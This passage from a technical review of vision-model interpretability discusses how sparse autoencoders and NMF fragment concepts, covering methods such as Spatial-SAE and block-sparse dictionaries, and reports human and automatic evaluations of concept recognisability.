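A large dictionary can also divide things too finely. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the heatmap of an autoencoder's concept often has holes inside the object it should cover, because different concepts account for neighbouring patches of the same region. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which scores each patch token separately. Shuffling an image's tokens doesn't change the objective, so a concept that covers a staircase gets no advantage over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

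The activations contain information about layout. In DINOv2, a token's neighbours predict it better than the same number of random tokens from the same image. To use this, the proposed Spatial-SAE splits the coefficients into two parts, U = S + R. The training objective penalises differences between neighbouring patches in S, which is meant for objects and surfaces, and favours contrast between neighbouring patches in R, which is meant for edges and small details.

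On artificial data with known concepts, this improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. The data had the same division into smooth and local parts that the method assumes, so a good result was likely. On DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues found that the concepts matched annotated regions better for all four types of autoencoder they modified. However, the change made reconstruction less accurate, mainly for fine detail.

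NMF also ignores the order of the rows of A, since shuffling them doesn't change its error. This may cause fewer problems in practice because NMF has fewer concepts. With k = 3, it can split a cow's body among at most three concepts.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe a different kind of fragmentation. Some concepts vary continuously, such as the angle of a curve or the direction of the light, and their activations form a curved surface that no single direction can represent. An ordinary autoencoder covers this surface with many separate concepts. The block-sparse methods in *Structuring Sparsity* instead treat a small group of directions as one concept, as Vielhaben and colleagues had done on a smaller scale. The size of the group's coefficients shows how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions show which version it is.

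In a test with artificial surfaces, one block recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in the matching surface, against about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The autoencoder's score appears to count only one direction per surface, which would make a high score very unlikely. In tests on real networks, most of the concepts recovered from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, had two to four dimensions. In an older convolutional network, a set of well-known curve-detecting neurons all responded to parts of one continuous curve concept.

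This criticism also applies to NMF, since each of its concepts is a single direction. But splitting isn't always a mistake. *Archetypal SAE* counts separate concepts for a rabbit's ears, face and paws as a success, and a person might agree. The three should be one concept if the network treats them alike, but their heatmaps can't show whether it does.

### Asking people about neurons and concepts

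None of these measures involves a human viewer. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments to test whether NMF concepts are easier to recognise than a network's individual channels, or neurons. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the attention checks.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or concept, nine that didn't, and two new images. They had to choose the new image that belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons per network. To find a matching concept for each one, they took the neuron's 300 strongest images, ran CRAFT on that layer with k = 10, and picked the concept that was most often the strongest in those images.

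The first experiment had a flaw. If the first group shows fish and the second shows dogs, anyone can put a new fish with the fish without knowing what the neuron responds to. The researchers therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related categories in the other two experiments.

| Experiment | NMF concepts (% correct) | Neurons (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 85.1 | 76.2 |
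| VGG-16, matched categories | 81.5 | 77.1 |

NMF concepts were significantly easier to recognise in all three. With matched categories on ResNet-50, the share of wrong answers fell from 24% to 15%. Concepts from later layers were clearer than those from earlier ones, but neurons showed no reliable trend. ResNet-50 looked more understandable than VGG-16 when people judged NMF concepts, but the two were about equal when people judged neurons.

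The advantage is modest, since people already did fairly well with neurons. The selection may also have helped NMF a little, because it favoured a pattern common among the 300 images. Colin and colleagues checked that the concepts affected the class scores at least as much as the neurons did, so the gain in clarity didn't come from choosing concepts that barely affect the network's output. They acknowledge that the matched categories only partly solved the problem with fish and dogs.

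They chose NMF over sparse autoencoders because NMF is more repeatable and because an autoencoder's concept vectors can contain negative numbers, while activations after a ReLU are never negative. Their experiments don't test that choice. A direct comparison would show people NMF concepts and autoencoder concepts from the same layer, in the same task.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for such a study. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model read captions of image patches and guess what a concept stands for. A language model then used that guess to predict how strong the concept would be in other patches. They scored each concept by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, and validated the score in a user study. Across sparse autoencoders trained on three transformers, this score was unrelated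 to reconstruction error, sparsity, distance from the data and the similarity between concept vectors. Those measures didn't correlate with one another either. Chiaburu and colleagues didn't test repeatability, so the concepts that return in every run could still be the ones people find easiest to understand.
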